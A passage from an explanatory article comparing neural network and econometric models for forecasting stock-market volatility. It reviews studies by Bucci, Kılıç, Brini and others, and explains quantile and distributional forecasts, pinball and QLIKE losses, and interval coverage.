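| LSTM | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| LSTM with predictors | 0.042 | 0.152 |
| NARX with predictors | 0.018 | 0.146 |

The NARX network's one-month error is too low for a genuine forecast. Because 21 daily returns measure a month's volatility imprecisely, even a forecaster who knew the true volatility would have a mean squared error of about 0.025. The real minimum is higher because daily returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution. The selected NARX network also had an error of 0.095 on its own training data, five times its test error. Information from the target month may have reached the network, although the paper does not show how.

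ARFIMA was also a weak benchmark, since in Bucci's test it did significantly worse at one month than a forecast that repeats the last known value. A fairer comparison is between the LSTM without predictors and LSTAR, a nonlinear autoregression that had an error of 0.130. The LSTM's RMSE was 8% lower than LSTAR's. At five months, NARX's RMSE was 11% lower than that of ARFIMA with predictors, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another working paper, Bucci concluded more cautiously that networks did not strongly outperform the competing models.

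Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin (2022), in *Can LSTM outperform volatility-econometric models?*, found much smaller differences on the same index, using 815 months of data and 245 test months. They forecast volatility itself, instead of its logarithm, one month ahead. HAR, the usual benchmark in this field, is a linear regression on averages of past volatility over short, medium and long windows. The errors are in percentage points of monthly volatility.

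| Model | RMSE | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned LSTM | 2.04 | 1.28 |
| Last month's volatility | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| HAR | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| ARIMA | 2.15 | 1.42 |
| Untuned LSTM | 2.36 | 1.44 |
| GARCH | 4.17 | 3.42 |

The tuned LSTM's RMSE was 5% lower than ARIMA's, a statistically significant difference. It was only 1.7% lower than the naive forecast's, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.83). HAR matched the LSTM on absolute error. Tuning moved the LSTM from one of the worst models to the best, and the most important setting was the number of past months used as input.

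GARCH's forecasts missed by 71% on average, a suspiciously large error. One possible explanation is that the forecasts were on a daily scale rather than a monthly one. A day's volatility is about 22% of a month's, so such forecasts would miss by about 78%.

### Daily volatility in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses daily data. Kılıç (2025), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, forecast the S&P 500's realised variance one day ahead, measured from five-minute returns. Kılıç refitted each model every year on all the data since 1996 and tested the forecasts from 2006 to 2023. With only past volatility as input, HAR had a mean squared error of 0.064, a feed-forward network 0.070 and an LSTM 0.078.

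Nearly all of the LSTM's extra error relative to HAR comes from two crisis years, 2008 and 2020. In 2008, the LSTM's error was 0.492 and HAR's was 0.313. The LSTM's training data at that point contained nothing like the financial crisis.

Kılıç's preferred model is a HAR model whose weights shift gradually as volatility speeds up or slows down. Its reported error for the whole period is 0.045, but its 18 yearly errors average 0.064, the same as HAR's average, so the claim that it clearly beats HAR is doubtful. The evidence that the networks did not beat HAR is stronger because the yearly figures support it.

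Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 50 assets: 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The target was the volatility of a single day, either one, five or 22 trading days ahead. The score is QLIKE, which for a realised variance $v$ and a forecast $f$ is

$$\frac{v}{f} - \log\frac{v}{f} - 1$$

The QLIKE loss penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. If the variance is 4, a forecast of 2 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 6 has a loss of 0.07. The table shows each model's loss divided by that of Log-HAR, a HAR model in logs, averaged over the assets.

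| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM (pretrained) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Log-HAR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ARMA in logs | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base (pretrained) | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |

Only TTM, the smallest of the nine with under a million weights, beat Log-HAR at every horizon, and by less than 2%. When Brini corrected the average level of all the forecasts, TTM kept its lead at 22 days but lost it at one and five days, so its lead at those shorter horizons came mostly from getting the level right rather than from tracking changes in volatility better. For an investor who adjusts holdings to keep volatility constant, TTM's advantage was worth a few hundredths of a percentage point a year before trading costs. The average of TTM's and Log-HAR's forecasts did as well as the best single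 model, and using it spares a forecaster from having to choose between them.

Earlier results are mixed. Kılıç describes a study by Christensen and co-authors in which neural networks beat HAR on Dow Jones stocks, especially at longer horizons, and another by Branco and co-authors in which nonlinear models had no significant advantage on ten stock indices.

Additional data may help more than a different model. Halousková and Lyócsa (2025), in *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, measured public attention to economic announcements from social media, news and web searches. These measures improved volatility forecasts for almost all of 404 US stocks. On days of extreme price movements, the average improvement was 15%. The gains appeared in the machine learning models.

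### Quantiles and fitted distributions

A network can turn its output into a range in two ways. The first is to produce several quantiles, each trained with its own pinball loss. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $q$ of quantile $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_\tau = \tau\max(y-q,\,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,\,0)$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and a forecast of 2,100 boxes, the loss is 90 if sales are 2,200 and 10 if sales are 2,000. Raising the forecast by one box reduces the loss by 0.9 when sales exceed the forecast and adds 0.1 when they fall short. These effects balance when sales fall short of the forecast 90% of the time, so minimising the loss gives the 90th percentile.

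This method assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it gives only the quantiles the network was trained on. TimesFM-3's outermost quantiles are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the widest interval it can give directly is 80%. Separately produced quantiles can also cross, for example when the 60th percentile is above the 70th. Ebrahim and El-Kotory sorted the quantiles to prevent this.

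The second way is to output the parameters of a distribution, as DeepAR does for product demand. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From GARCH to Neural Network for Volatility Forecast*, show how close this is to GARCH. GARCH(1,1) is a recurrent network with one memory cell, the variance, and no activation function. Training either model on a normal distribution minimises

$$\frac{\log\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

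summed over the observations. For a squared error of 18, this loss is 4.8 if the forecast variance was 2, 3.1 if it was 3.6 and 1.9 if it was 18. The model thus learns to raise its variance before large errors without ever seeing the true variance. A fitted distribution gives any quantile, including extreme ones, but these are only as good as the assumed shape. Zhao and colleagues also trained with Student's t distribution, which allows for more extreme returns. On daily data for five assets, an LSTM with a GARCH model built into it forecast better than either alone.

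### Judging coverage and width

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, takes many observations to measure reliably. With 60 test months, an accurate 80% interval should contain 48 outcomes on average, but anything from 42 to 54 is compatible with chance. Average coverage can also hide failures in turbulent months, so Kılıç used two tests. The first checks whether the share of misses is right, and the second checks whether the misses are also independent rather than clustered.

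Width matters because a forecaster can reach any coverage by making the interval wide enough. Pinball loss accounts for both width and coverage. For an 80% interval, the losses at the 10th and 90th percentiles add up to a tenth of the interval's width, plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. In the month after the shock in the GARCH example, the expected total is 0.67 for the ±2.4 interval and 0.71 for the ±1.8 interval. Using the correct variance lowers the loss by only about 6%, even though the variance that month is 80% above normal. In ordinary months the gain is smaller.

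### When the range matters more than the point forecast

The range matters most when forecasting too high and forecasting too low have different costs. If a lost sale costs a firm nine times as much as an unsold box, the firm should stock the 90th percentile of demand. With expected sales of 2,000 boxes and normally distributed demand, that is 2,128 boxes when the standard deviation is 100 and 2,256 when it is 200. The point forecast is 2,000 in both cases, and a firm that ordered that many would run out in half of all months.

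The variance forecast also matters when a decision depends on a limit. Suppose a fund must sell assets if an index falls by 8% or more in a month. If monthly changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4%, the probability of a forced sale is 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 8%, the probability is 16%, although the forecast of the index is the same.

The range of outcomes can also be easier to predict than the median. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 monthly series. They chose the network's settings on 1980–1999 data and tested it on later years. Compared with constant percentiles estimated from past changes, the network reduced pinball loss by about 5% at the median, 25% at the 90th percentile and 17% at the 95th, but left it almost unchanged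 at the 5th. The network was therefore useful for predicting sharp rises in unemployment but almost no help in predicting sharp falls.

These gains did not require a nonlinear model. A linear version with the same kind of penalty on large weights cut the loss by 22% at the 90th percentile and 28% at the 95th. The study used revised data, so a forecaster working in real time might have gained less.

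If an error of 100 boxes costs the same in either direction, the planner can make the decision from the median alone and needs a range only to judge how much to trust it.
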